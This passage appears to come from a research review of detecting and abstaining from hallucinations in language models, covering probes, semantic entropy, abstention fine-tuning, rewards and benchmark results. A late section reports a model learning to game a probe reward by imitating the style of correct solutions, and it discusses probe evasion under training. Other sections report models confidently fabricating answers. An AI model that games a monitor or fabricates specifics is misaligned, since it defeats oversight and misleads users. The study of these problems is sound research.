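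A specific's score is the highest p among its tokens. If the three parts of "22 August 1985" score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, the date scores 0.7. The researchers chose the maximum because an error may lie in only part of a specific, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". Training first penalizes wrong scores at every token, then gradually shifts to penalizing only the highest score in each specific.

Claude sometimes marked a journal's name, volume and page numbers together as one detail, which then received a single score. A high score indicates that something in the reference is wrong, but only the individual token scores could show which part.

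The second detector adds LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model with relatively little compute. LoRA leaves a model's weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% as many as W. The researchers trained these additions together with the probe. The linear probe tests what the hidden states already contain. Training with LoRA changes those states, so the second detector tests what a model can learn to compute about its own text.

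Fine-tuning can also make the model's answers worse. With the settings behind most of the reported LoRA results, GPT-4.1 rated the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's answers better than the original's in only 34% of comparisons. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities raised this to 53% and lowered the detector's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

### Semantic entropy and other output signals

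The main rival method, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers repeatedly. For each specific, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before it and had the model write ten continuations. GPT-4.1 grouped the continuations that meant the same thing. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of continuations in each group, the semantic entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

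Suppose a model continues the text "She was born on" ten times. If all ten continuations give 14 March 1987, some of them written as "March 14, 1987", they form one group and H is 0. If eight give one date and two give another, H is 0.50. If all ten give different dates, H is ln 10, or about 2.30. H is also 0 if the model gives the same wrong date ten times, so the method can't catch errors that a model repeats consistently.

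The team also tested two signals that take less compute. Perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model gave the token it wrote. Token entropy applies the formula above to the probabilities of all possible next tokens, without grouping them by meaning. The table shows the AUROC of each method for Llama 3.3 70B. HealthBench contains medical questions that the detectors had not trained on, and MATH has mathematics problems.

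| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes had their largest advantage on long answers. One likely reason is that a long text can continue truthfully in many ways. After "She was born in", a model that has reliably learned the goalkeeper's birthplace and birth year may continue with either, so its continuations can differ in meaning without any uncertainty about the facts. A short trivia question usually has only one right answer, so disagreement between a model's answers is a better sign that it hasn't learned the fact.

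On short answers, token entropy can outperform a linear probe. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe. Only the LoRA probe did better, at 0.97. The TriviaQA scores are inflated for every method because the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all five samples or incorrectly in all five.

Models were much worse at detecting hallucinations in their own long answers than in their short ones. The researchers picked sentences from each model's answer and asked the model whether they contained a hallucination. The replies had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question helped only slightly.

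### False alarms

Obeso and colleagues also reported recall at a false-alarm rate of 10%, because a user cannot work out from an AUROC how many warnings will be wrong. They set the cutoff so that the detector flagged 10% of the supported specifics, then measured the share of fabrications it caught. On LongFact, the LoRA probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught 72%, the linear probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%.

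The LoRA probe's usefulness depends on how common fabrications are. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 specifics, 200 of which are fabricated. The probe catches about 145 of the 200 and also flags 80 of the 800 true ones, so 64% of its warnings are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 are fabricated, it catches 36 and flags 95 of the 950 true ones, so only 27% of its warnings are right. As models improve and fabricate less, a larger share of a detector's warnings will be false, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

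Errors in Claude's labels could raise or lower these figures. When Claude marks a fabrication as supported, a detector that correctly flags it is scored as raising a false alarm. Claude may also mark true but obscure facts as fabricated, and a detector that has learned the same bias is scored as correct when it flags them.

The two probes did about equally well on different types of specifics, the most common of which were dates, people and organizations. The software that sorted the specifics has no category for citations or codes. Some test prompts asked for references, but the study doesn't score them separately, so it doesn't show how well the probes detect an invented DOI.

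Some errors also have no single false specific to flag. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy and the year are real, but the person may never have been elected. Claude often marked the whole phrase in such cases. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) instead applies linear probes to whole claims, which suits this kind of error better. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) report in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that Han and colleagues compared their probes with methods that sample many answers, measuring both accuracy and computation. Obeso and colleagues preferred specifics because a program can score them as the model writes, but must wait for the end of a sentence to extract a claim.

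### Other models and other tasks

A detector can run inside a different model from the one that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of their five models, then ran each model on the other models' answers while its probe scored them. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's AUROC on its own model's answers. Probes on larger models did better, and fabrications by smaller models were easier to detect.

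Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found a similar pattern on TriviaQA with three Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 12B. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers. But the detector on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, usually did better than the other detectors, even on the smaller models' answers.

Like the experiments by Ashuach and colleagues, these results suggest that much of what probes detect in one model can also be detected in another model that reads the same text. When a second model reads "born on 22 August 1985", its internal signals can reflect that the goalkeeper is obscure, or may reflect that the date is wrong. A developer could therefore use one detector for several models, but the results are weaker evidence that a model has internal access to gaps in its own knowledge.

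Probes transferred less consistently between tasks. On TriviaQA, the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on trivia. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers, regardless of how much trivia was in their training data. This is inconvenient because trivia answers are much easier to label.

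The probes reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 on MATH, which is surprising because they had never trained on mathematics. The scoring may explain part of this, because each solution's score was its highest token score, and longer solutions have more chances to contain a high-scoring token. If harder problems need longer solutions, length alone would help identify wrong answers. But perplexity and token entropy were scored the same way and reached 0.78 and 0.69 on Llama 3.3 70B, so length probably doesn't explain the whole result.

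Mrykhin and Malykh developed PEP, which inserts a few learned vectors into the model's input to make its hidden states easier for a linear probe to read. On Qwen3-32B, this raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.76 to 0.87. But when they trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets and tested them on the third, they found almost no transfer.

| Dataset left out of training | Linear probe | PEP |
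|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MedQA (medical multiple choice) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Most of these scores are close to chance. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on about 25,000 answers on many topics, with many labelled specifics in each long answer. This variety may be why their probes transferred better. Mrykhin and Malykh's three datasets also differ greatly in format, from a one-word answer to a worked solution. A detector trained on biographies may not work on clinical codes, so developers need to test it on them.

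### Withholding answers on SimpleQA

Obeso and colleagues also used their detector to make models abstain. On SimpleQA, they scored each token as the model wrote it. If any token scored above 0.5, they stopped the answer and replaced it with "I don't know". They used the LoRA version with the stronger penalty for changing the model. They reported how often each model attempted an answer and how often those attempts were right, which gives the following results per 100 questions.

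| Model | Right, no detector | Wrong, no detector | Right, with detector | Wrong, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 8.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2 | 54.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 | 24.0 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.4 | 75.0 | 1.3 | 9.9 |

The detector removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, but also 46% to 71% of the right ones. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a penalty of one point per error, the detector raises Llama 3.3 70B's score from −34 points to about zero. A model that declined every question would also score zero. With a penalty of three points, the monitored model scores −19, which is worse than declining everything. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the loss of right answers makes the method impractical for now.

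### What hidden states add to the output

A probe's AUROC doesn't show whether a developer needs hidden states, because the text and the token probabilities might contain the same information. Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with one output signal at a time, and none of those signals used the wording of the answer. They did not test a classifier that uses only the text. Such a classifier could learn, for instance, that page numbers in minor journals are often invented.

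Li and colleagues tested this by building the strongest detector they could from the output and the prompt, then measuring how much hidden states improved it:

gain = AUROC(output + hidden states) − AUROC(output)

In the main task, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B read a description of a software weakness or a hacking technique and had to supply its code. The weaknesses came from CWE and the techniques from ATT&CK, two catalogues that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A response counted as an error if it contained a code that was in neither catalogue and had not been copied from the prompt. About 8% of Qwen's 8,664 responses and 4% of Llama's 8,810 were errors. In a second task, the same models answered about 1,750 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

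The output-side detector combines five kinds of information. For the code task, these are the code, the format of the response, its full text, the prompt, and a group of confidence signals. The confidence signals include token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and the model's stated confidence. A separate classifier turns each kind into a score, and a final classifier combines the five scores. To test hidden states, the researchers added a sixth score from a linear probe, which read the tokens of the code or the letter of the chosen option.

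| Model and task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain | Gain as a share of the distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, codes | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama, codes | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |

All four gains are clearly above zero, but those on codes are tiny. Adding a probe that has an AUROC of 0.94 on its own improves Qwen's detector by less than 0.002, partly because the output-only detector is already within 0.011 of a perfect score. As a share of the possible improvement, the gains on codes are close to Qwen's gain on multiple choice.

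The gain from hidden states also depends on how good the output-only detector is. When Li and colleagues removed the confidence signals from Qwen's multiple-choice detector, its AUROC fell to 0.57. The gain from adding hidden states then rose from 0.03 to 0.26, even though the combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.83. A study that compared its probe only with the weaker detector would have greatly overstated what hidden states add.

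Llama's gain on multiple choice has a similar cause. Llama usually explained its choice, while Qwen usually gave only a letter. The original detector used the text of the chosen option but not the explanation. When the researchers added the explanation, Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039, or 17% of the distance to 1.

A linear probe may be the better choice for a developer who finds it impractical to sample several answers to each question, even if the probe adds little information beyond the output-only detector. The output-only detector needs those repeated answers, while the probe needs only the hidden states that the model has already computed.

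### Codes that appear in both training and test sets

In the code task, a classifier that saw only the code detected Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the full text of the response gave 0.93, and using the confidence signals gave 0.80.

The score is so high partly because the same codes appear in the training and test sets. Suppose Qwen gives the non-existent code CWE-9999 in response to two different descriptions. Li and colleagues put all responses to the same prompt in the same set, but the two descriptions are different prompts, so one response can be in the training set and the other in the test set. The classifier can then learn from the first response that CWE-9999 is false and recognize the code in the second. It can also learn this way that a code such as CWE-79 is real.

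This works because a code either exists or doesn't, whatever the question. But a classifier can't learn from a birthday alone that it is wrong, because "22 August 1985" is false for the goalkeeper and true for thousands of other people.

The probe could have benefited from the same repetition, because the hidden states at a code's tokens also contain information about which code it is. In one variation, Li and colleagues turned each code into a sentence stating that it exists and trained a probe on those sentences. This raised the AUROC of Qwen's hidden states from 0.94 to 0.98, but about 94% of the test sentences also appeared word for word in the training set. Even then, the AUROC was only 0.004 higher than the output's. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate memorized codes from any more general ability to recognize false ones.

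The researchers could not solve this by testing the detector only on codes absent from its training data. When they linked all responses that shared a prompt or a code, 99.2% formed one connected group, which they could not divide between training and test sets. They tried two other ways of grouping Qwen's responses.

In the first, they divided the codes into five blocks without looking at which were real, then tested on one block at a time, counting only the codes in that block. The output-only detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Hidden states alone reached 0.83. Adding them to the output-only detector raised its score by 0.029 to 0.84, again about 15% of the distance to 1. The fall suggests that repeated codes had inflated the original scores, although the new task also differs in which responses and codes count. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers could not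 rule out that the output-only detector did noticeably worse than the confidence signals alone.

In the second, Li and colleagues allowed real codes, but not invented ones, to appear in both sets. Hidden states then added 0.014, but they could not show that the combined detector was better than one that used only the code. The grouping itself may explain this, because a classifier can treat familiar codes as real and unfamiliar ones as suspect when every code that appears in both sets is real.

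A program can check whether a code exists in either of these two catalogues, so such a detector is unnecessary. As with the clinical codes in Born and colleagues' study, a real code that belongs to something else is harder to catch. Li and colleagues count such codes as correct, so a detector trained on their labels would probably miss them, as would a lookup.

### Other tests of the same question

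Other comparisons give mixed results. Kazei found that predicting correctness from hidden states beat the best prediction from the prompt alone by about three percentage points or less in Qwen3-1.7B, but by 21 to 25 points in Llama 3.2 3B on balanced samples of two trivia tests. In the largest Bielik model, uncertainty about the first token of the answer predicted errors about as well as Brzezinka's measures of neuron activity did.

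Adding hidden states can make a detector worse. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested detectors on answers that Mistral 7B based on documents in its prompt. Detectors that used only features of the output scored 0.77 to 0.83, and adding hidden states lowered the scores to 0.75 to 0.79. The researchers added 16,384 numbers from four layers directly to their other features, which makes it easy for a classifier to learn accidental patterns. Li and colleagues avoided this by first reducing the hidden states to one score. The errors were also of a different kind, because the correct information was in the prompt and the model did not have to recall it.

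A detector can also score well because of how researchers built a test. *PARALLAX* (2026) points out that HaluEval, a popular benchmark, puts the correct and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt, so a detector can rely on differences in wording unrelated to a model's uncertainty. Obeso and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling text that the models wrote themselves.

The tests also define errors differently, so only some credit a detector for catching a name, date, citation or code that is real but wrong.

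| Test | What counted as an error | Real but wrong specifics count as errors | What the researchers compared the detector with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues, long answers | A specific that a web search did not support | Yes | One output signal at a time |
| Obeso and colleagues, SimpleQA | A wrong short answer | Yes | The same model without a detector |
| Li and colleagues, codes | A code that is in neither catalogue | No | Five kinds of output and prompt information combined |
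| Li and colleagues, multiple choice | A wrong option | Yes | Five kinds of output and prompt information combined |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | A wrong answer in trivia, medicine or mathematics | Yes | A linear probe, the answer's probability and the model's own assessment |

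## Tests of abstention based on internal signals

Once a developer has chosen a detector's cutoff, they can measure how well the model abstains by its coverage (the share of requests it still answers) and the error rate among those answers. A stricter cutoff usually lowers both.

### Coverage and errors

Suppose a model gives users 1,000 identifiers, 300 of them fabricated. A detector catches 80% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of the correct identifiers. These rates are assumed; Obeso and colleagues' best detector caught 72% at the same false-alarm rate. The detector withholds 240 fabrications and 70 correct identifiers. Users see the other 690, of which 60 are false, so coverage is 69% and the error rate falls from 30% to 8.7%. The table compares this with a model that fabricates only 5% of the identifiers.

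| | 300 of 1,000 fabricated | 50 of 1,000 fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications withheld | 240 | 40 |
| Correct identifiers withheld | 70 | 95 |
| Identifiers shown | 690 | 865 |
| False among those shown | 60 (8.7%) | 10 (1.2%) |
| Correct among those withheld | 23% | 70% |

With the better model, the detector withholds 95 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so about 70% of what it withholds is correct. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, it helps only if the penalty for an error is more than about 2.4 points, which corresponds to a confidence target of 70%. With the weaker model, it helps once the penalty reaches 0.3 points. A developer who improves a model therefore has to choose the cutoff again.

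For any detector, the error rate among the identifiers shown is

F(1 − c) / [F(1 − c) + (1 − F)(1 − a)]

where F is the share of identifiers that are fabricated, c is the share of fabrications caught and a is the false-alarm rate. A clinical database might tolerate an error rate of 0.1%. In the first case, with 630 correct identifiers on display, that leaves room for about 0.6 of the 300 fabrications. The detector would have to catch about 99.8% of them without raising more false alarms.

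Removing the last few errors can mean withholding many right answers, as a Stanford course project shows. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target. The model's first answer was right about 55% of the time, and a linear probe separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. When the model answered only the half of the puzzles with the best probe scores, 98% of its answers were right. When it answered only a third, 99.2% were right. Per 100 puzzles, the stricter cutoff withheld about 16 more right answers to remove less than one wrong one, and the error rate was still eight times the 0.1% target. Errors in recalling arbitrary facts are probably harder to detect, because a Countdown solution contains the arithmetic that makes it right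 or wrong.

### Fine-tuning a model to abstain

Developers can also use internal signals during training, so that the finished model abstains without a separate detector. In R-Tuning, a common method, developers ask a model many questions, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune it on the result. Some of these labels are misleading, because a model can answer correctly by chance, or the format can make it fail a question it could otherwise answer.

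An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, used a probe to remove the doubtful examples. They trained it on 10,000 trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. For every other training question, they then computed

d = (w · h + b) / ‖w‖

where h is the hidden state, w and b are the probe's weights and constant, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A positive d means the probe expects a right answer, and a value far from zero means it is confident. Near zero, in what the researchers call the gray zone, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6. They kept only the quarter of the questions farthest from zero and taught the model to answer those with a positive d and decline those with a negative one.

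Their main measure, reliability, combines two scores that reward answering known questions and declining unknown ones. On TriviaQA, it rose from 74.4 with R-Tuning to 77.1 for Llama 3 8B, and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen3-8B. It also rose on tests the models had not trained on, such as SimpleQA, where Llama went from 25.4 to 30.7 and Qwen from 21.0 to 21.7.

The gain may come more from removing doubtful training examples than from using hidden states to find them. In another comparison, the researchers asked Qwen each training question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. Without a probe, this method scored 76.2 on TriviaQA. The probe version scored 77.6 when the probe read the end of the question and 75.6 when it read the end of the answer. Using a probe does, however, avoid generating ten answers per question.

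Part of the reliability measure is uninformative on SimpleQA. The score for declining unknown questions is

2 × unknown declined / (2 × unknown declined + known declined + unknown answered)

Llama knew only 6.8% of the answers, so a model that declined every question would score 96.5 out of 100 for declining the unknown ones. The fine-tuned versions scored 94.8 and 96.0. The combined measure does penalize a model that declines everything, because it would score zero for answering known questions.

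An and colleagues report the shares of right and wrong answers on a test where the prompt included a passage containing the correct answer. The errors in this test come from misreading the passage, not from gaps in memory, but the figures still show the trade-off in each method.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to decline | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% | 29% |
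| Prompt allows "I don't know" | 58.1% | 17.9% | 24.0% | 24% |
| R-Tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% | 27.2% | 16% |
| Probe labels, no filtering | 67.3% | 13.0% | 19.7% | 16% |
| Probe labels, gray zone removed | 55.8% | 9.2% | 35.0% | 14% |

(The fourth row uses a probe that reads the question and the last row one that reads the answer, the better variant of each by right answers.)

Removing the gray zone produced the fewest errors. Compared with using the probe's labels unfiltered, it avoided 3.8 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 11.5 right ones, so it is the better choice only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than about three right answers. The researchers also varied the mix of training examples and found that more "I don't know" examples lowered the shares of both wrong and right answers. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can't eliminate fabrication and excessive abstention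 at the same time.

The fine-tuned Qwen declined 94.5% of questions about invented entities but only 67.6% of questions with a false premise about ordinary things. An and colleagues suggest that familiar subjects give a model an illusion of knowledge, which would fit the case of Karpathy's paper. But Llama declined 98.2% of questions about invented entities and 99.2% of unanswerable questions about real ones, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. These tests contain only questions that a model should decline, so they can't show whether it also declines questions it should answer.

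A probe can also help a developer decide what to teach a model. In *KA2L*, Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used one to find questions a model was unsure about, then fine-tuned the model on the answers. They report that this matched the results of training on the full dataset with about half as much labelling and computing. However, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues showed that teaching a model new facts can make it more likely to get other questions wrong.

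### Rewards for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and receives a reward for each attempt. The obvious way to teach abstention is to reward a right answer most, a wrong answer least, and "I don't know" somewhere in between. *KARL* (2026) describes a problem with this scheme. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model writes several replies to each question, and training makes a reply more or less likely according to its advantage:

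advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model gives six wrong birthdays for the goalkeeper and abstains twice. If a wrong answer earns −1, each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 whether it earns 0.5 or −0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in size. Any reward for abstaining that is higher than the reward for a wrong answer therefore pushes the model towards abstaining just as hard. *KARL* found that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions dominated this part of training. If the model then abstains every time, all rewards in a group are equal and the model stops learning, even about questions it might have learned to answer.

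The size of the reward does matter when a group also contains right answers. An abstention then has a positive advantage only if its reward exceeds the average reward of the attempts. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, and a share q of the attempts are right, that average is 2q − 1. A reward of zero for abstaining therefore favours abstention when the model is right less than half the time, equivalent to a confidence target of 50%. This may be why *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the abstention reward gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced errors without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

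*KARL* replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on an estimate of what the model knows. It splits training into two stages, one for exploring the limits of that knowledge and one for learning when to abstain.

### Probes as rewards

All these rewards require knowing the right answer. Trivia questions with an answer key are easy to grade, but a long biography may contain dozens of specifics that a grader has to look up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, replaced the grader with probes. They estimate that 300 training steps with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a web search as the grader would have cost about $344,000. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800.

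One study trained four probes on hidden states from Gemma 3 12B, using labels from Gemini. The first probe finds specific details in a long answer, and the second estimates whether each one is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. The other two probes score retractions and corrections, and their scores form part of the reward. A retraction is a late form of abstention, because the model withdraws a detail, such as a birthday, that it has already given.

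The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Out of every 100 false claims by the original model, 10 disappeared because training changed what the model wrote. Another 35 disappeared because the corrections stayed in the text and affected what the model wrote next. The corrections and retractions themselves resolved a net 13, leaving 42.

Much of the benefit comes from monitoring the text rather than from using probes as rewards. Gemma without the reward training made about 31% fewer false claims when it had the same monitor and corrections in its text. According to Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, 24.9 points of that reduction came from the effect of the corrections on later text. The full 58% reduction also requires generating 32 versions of each correction and using the probes to select one.

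Without the monitor, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims but about as many claims overall, 63.4 per answer compared with 63.6. So it had not learned to leave out doubtful details, but it may have learned to choose details to which it assigned higher confidence.

The monitor caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. Of the false claims it caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. The system therefore corrected or properly retracted about a third of the false claims that the model still made. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results. The researchers checked many labels by hand, but a bias in Gemini's judgements, such as distrust of obscure facts, could still affect the labels and the grades.

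### Whether models learn to evade the probe

A model trained against a probe might learn to score well on it without becoming more accurate. Its hidden states could change so that the probe no longer flags a false birthday, or it could adopt a writing style that the probe wrongly scores as accurate.

Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so changes in the trained model's own hidden states couldn't affect the reward. To see whether those hidden states had changed anyway, the researchers ran the same probes on the trained model and used them to choose among its corrections. The success rates were essentially the same as with the frozen copy. Goodfire concludes that it was easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations. The researchers checked only one training run and acknowledge that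 longer training might produce evasion.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a similar result from other researchers, who found that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even if training uses its score, as long as no gradient passes through the probe. A gradient would show exactly how to adjust the hidden states to improve the score. Without one, training uses only the score each reply received. The same paper cites a finding by Nabi (2026) that GRPO can rotate the direction a probe reads while leaving the information intact. An old probe could then fail even though a new one would work, so a developer should retest a probe after every round of training.

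A frozen copy can't prevent a model from learning a misleading style. When Yeung and Ramaswamy used their Countdown probe as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, although the probe had been nearly perfect before. The model had learned to imitate the style and structure that happened to accompany correct solutions in the probe's training data. Accuracy did not collapse when they multiplied the probe's score by the result of an exact check, because a wrong solution then received almost no reward even if the probe scored it highly.

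The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their opposite results. Yeung and Ramaswamy's model has about half a billion parameters, compared with 12 billion for Gemma, and their probe read the model being trained rather than a frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues also multiplied the probe's score by Gemma's own ratings of whether a correction was legible and on topic, which may have made it harder for empty text to earn a high reward. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time. The exact check that protected the Countdown model is also unavailable for most facts, and a probe would be unnecessary if developers could easily check facts such as birthdays.

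### How often current models abstain

Tests of commercial models show how often the models abstain, but not whether they rely on internal signals to do so. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on randomly chosen entities from Wikidata, many of them obscure. Each question asked for an overview of about 200 words that had to include three details, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. The questions included no invitation to decline. The table shows some results for models from 2025.

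| Model | Declined | Described the wrong thing, as a share of answers | Requested details wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 11% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 10% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 13% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 14% | 27% |

Claude Opus 4.1 declined more than a third of the questions and GPT-4.1 declined almost none, yet the answers they gave were about equally accurate. GPT-4.1 may have known more of the entities. But the models' remaining errors were mostly about details of subjects they had described roughly correctly. The ten proprietary models averaged 13% wrong descriptions and 29% wrong or missing details, while the five smallest open models averaged 55% and 52%. Larger models thus improved more at recognizing a subject than at recalling its details, and a familiarity signal is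 least useful for details.

The last column overstates fabrication because it counts omitted details as wrong. An answer that describes the goalkeeper's career correctly but says "I don't know" about her birthday gets the same mark for that detail as one that gives an invented date.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives models a clearer reason to abstain. Its 6,000 questions require short, exact answers, and the prompt tells the model to answer only if confident. In the first results, published in November 2025, only three of 36 models had more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest.

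Scores have risen sharply since then. The best of those 36 models scored 4.8 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). Artificial Analysis later gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 44 on the original version, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers an October 2026 version that leaves out questions most models had come to answer correctly. It lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46.

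The leading models reached these scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the newer questions, and its score implies that it was wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Together with its score, this implies that it was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on 5%. Of the questions each model answered, Fable therefore got roughly 24% wrong and Carbon 7%. Fable would outscore Carbon only if a wrong answer lost less than about half a point. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, the lowest rate of any model, but it wasn't in the top three, so it must have been right on fewer than half of all questions.

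A newer model doesn't necessarily abstain better. On the original test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. But of the questions it didn't get right, it gave wrong answers to 72.6%, up from 63.6%. It gained about 1.8 right answers and 1.8 wrong ones per 100 questions, so the two models had the same score. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, attempted 87.8%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, it had a hallucination rate of 50% because it often answered when uncertain.

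At least one general ranking of models now rewards abstention. In Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index v5.0, AA-Omniscience accounts for 15% of the total, 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. Unlike the net score, the hallucination rate can get worse when a model answers more questions correctly, because its denominator is the number of questions the model didn't get right. If the index uses the raw percentages, a model with Fable 5.1's results would lose slightly by turning an abstention into a right answer. On a set of 100 questions, its accuracy would rise by one point, but its hallucination rate would rise by 2.2 points, from 22/32 to 22/31.

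AA-Omniscience excludes, by design, questions about publication details and page numbers, except in fields such as law where people need to know specific sections. Its results therefore can't show how often current models invent references.

### Looking the answer up

Instead of abstaining, a program can often look up an identifier in the register that assigned it. The simplest lookup checks only whether the identifier exists. Suppose that, of the 300 fabrications in the earlier example, 200 don't exist and 100 belong to other items. The check removes the 200 and withholds no correct identifiers, but 100 of the remaining 800 are false. That error rate of 12.5% is worse than the detector's 8.7%. Running the detector on those 800 as well would leave 20 false identifiers among 650, or 3.1%, if it caught identifiers that belong to other items at the same 80% rate.

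Comparing the register's entry with the item the user asked about is better, because it exposes a DOI that belongs to another article. Better still, a program can search the register by name and copy the identifier it finds. This can give the user a correct identifier, whereas a detector could only leave it blank. However, in Born and colleagues' experiment with SNOMED CT, the models still often ended up with a wrong code, even though the search nearly eliminated non-existent ones.

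Search results can also mislead a model that would otherwise be unsure. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a probe estimated a 61% chance that Qwen3-8B knew where Latin originated. After the model read a passage containing the expected answer, "Italic languages", the estimate fell to 46%. An irrelevant second passage raised it to 72%, and the model answered "River Tiber". An abstention cutoff chosen for questions alone may therefore fail when the prompt contains search results.

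Models that search still need to be able to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) notes that developers mostly train search agents with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for anything else, the same scheme that Kalai and colleagues criticize in benchmarks. The paper adds abstention as a possible outcome when the evidence is insufficient. Search seems to be improving faster than memory, at least at Google. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of answering with search, and 35% fewer on a test of recall.

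Many specific details are not listed in any register. No organization publishes the birthday of every footballer or handball player, and the first page of a conference paper from 1987 may appear only in the printed volume. Some registers are incomplete, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that a detail was invented. Many real older papers, for example, have no DOI. Zhao and colleagues first searched two large catalogues, and even these failed to match many references that were probably genuine.

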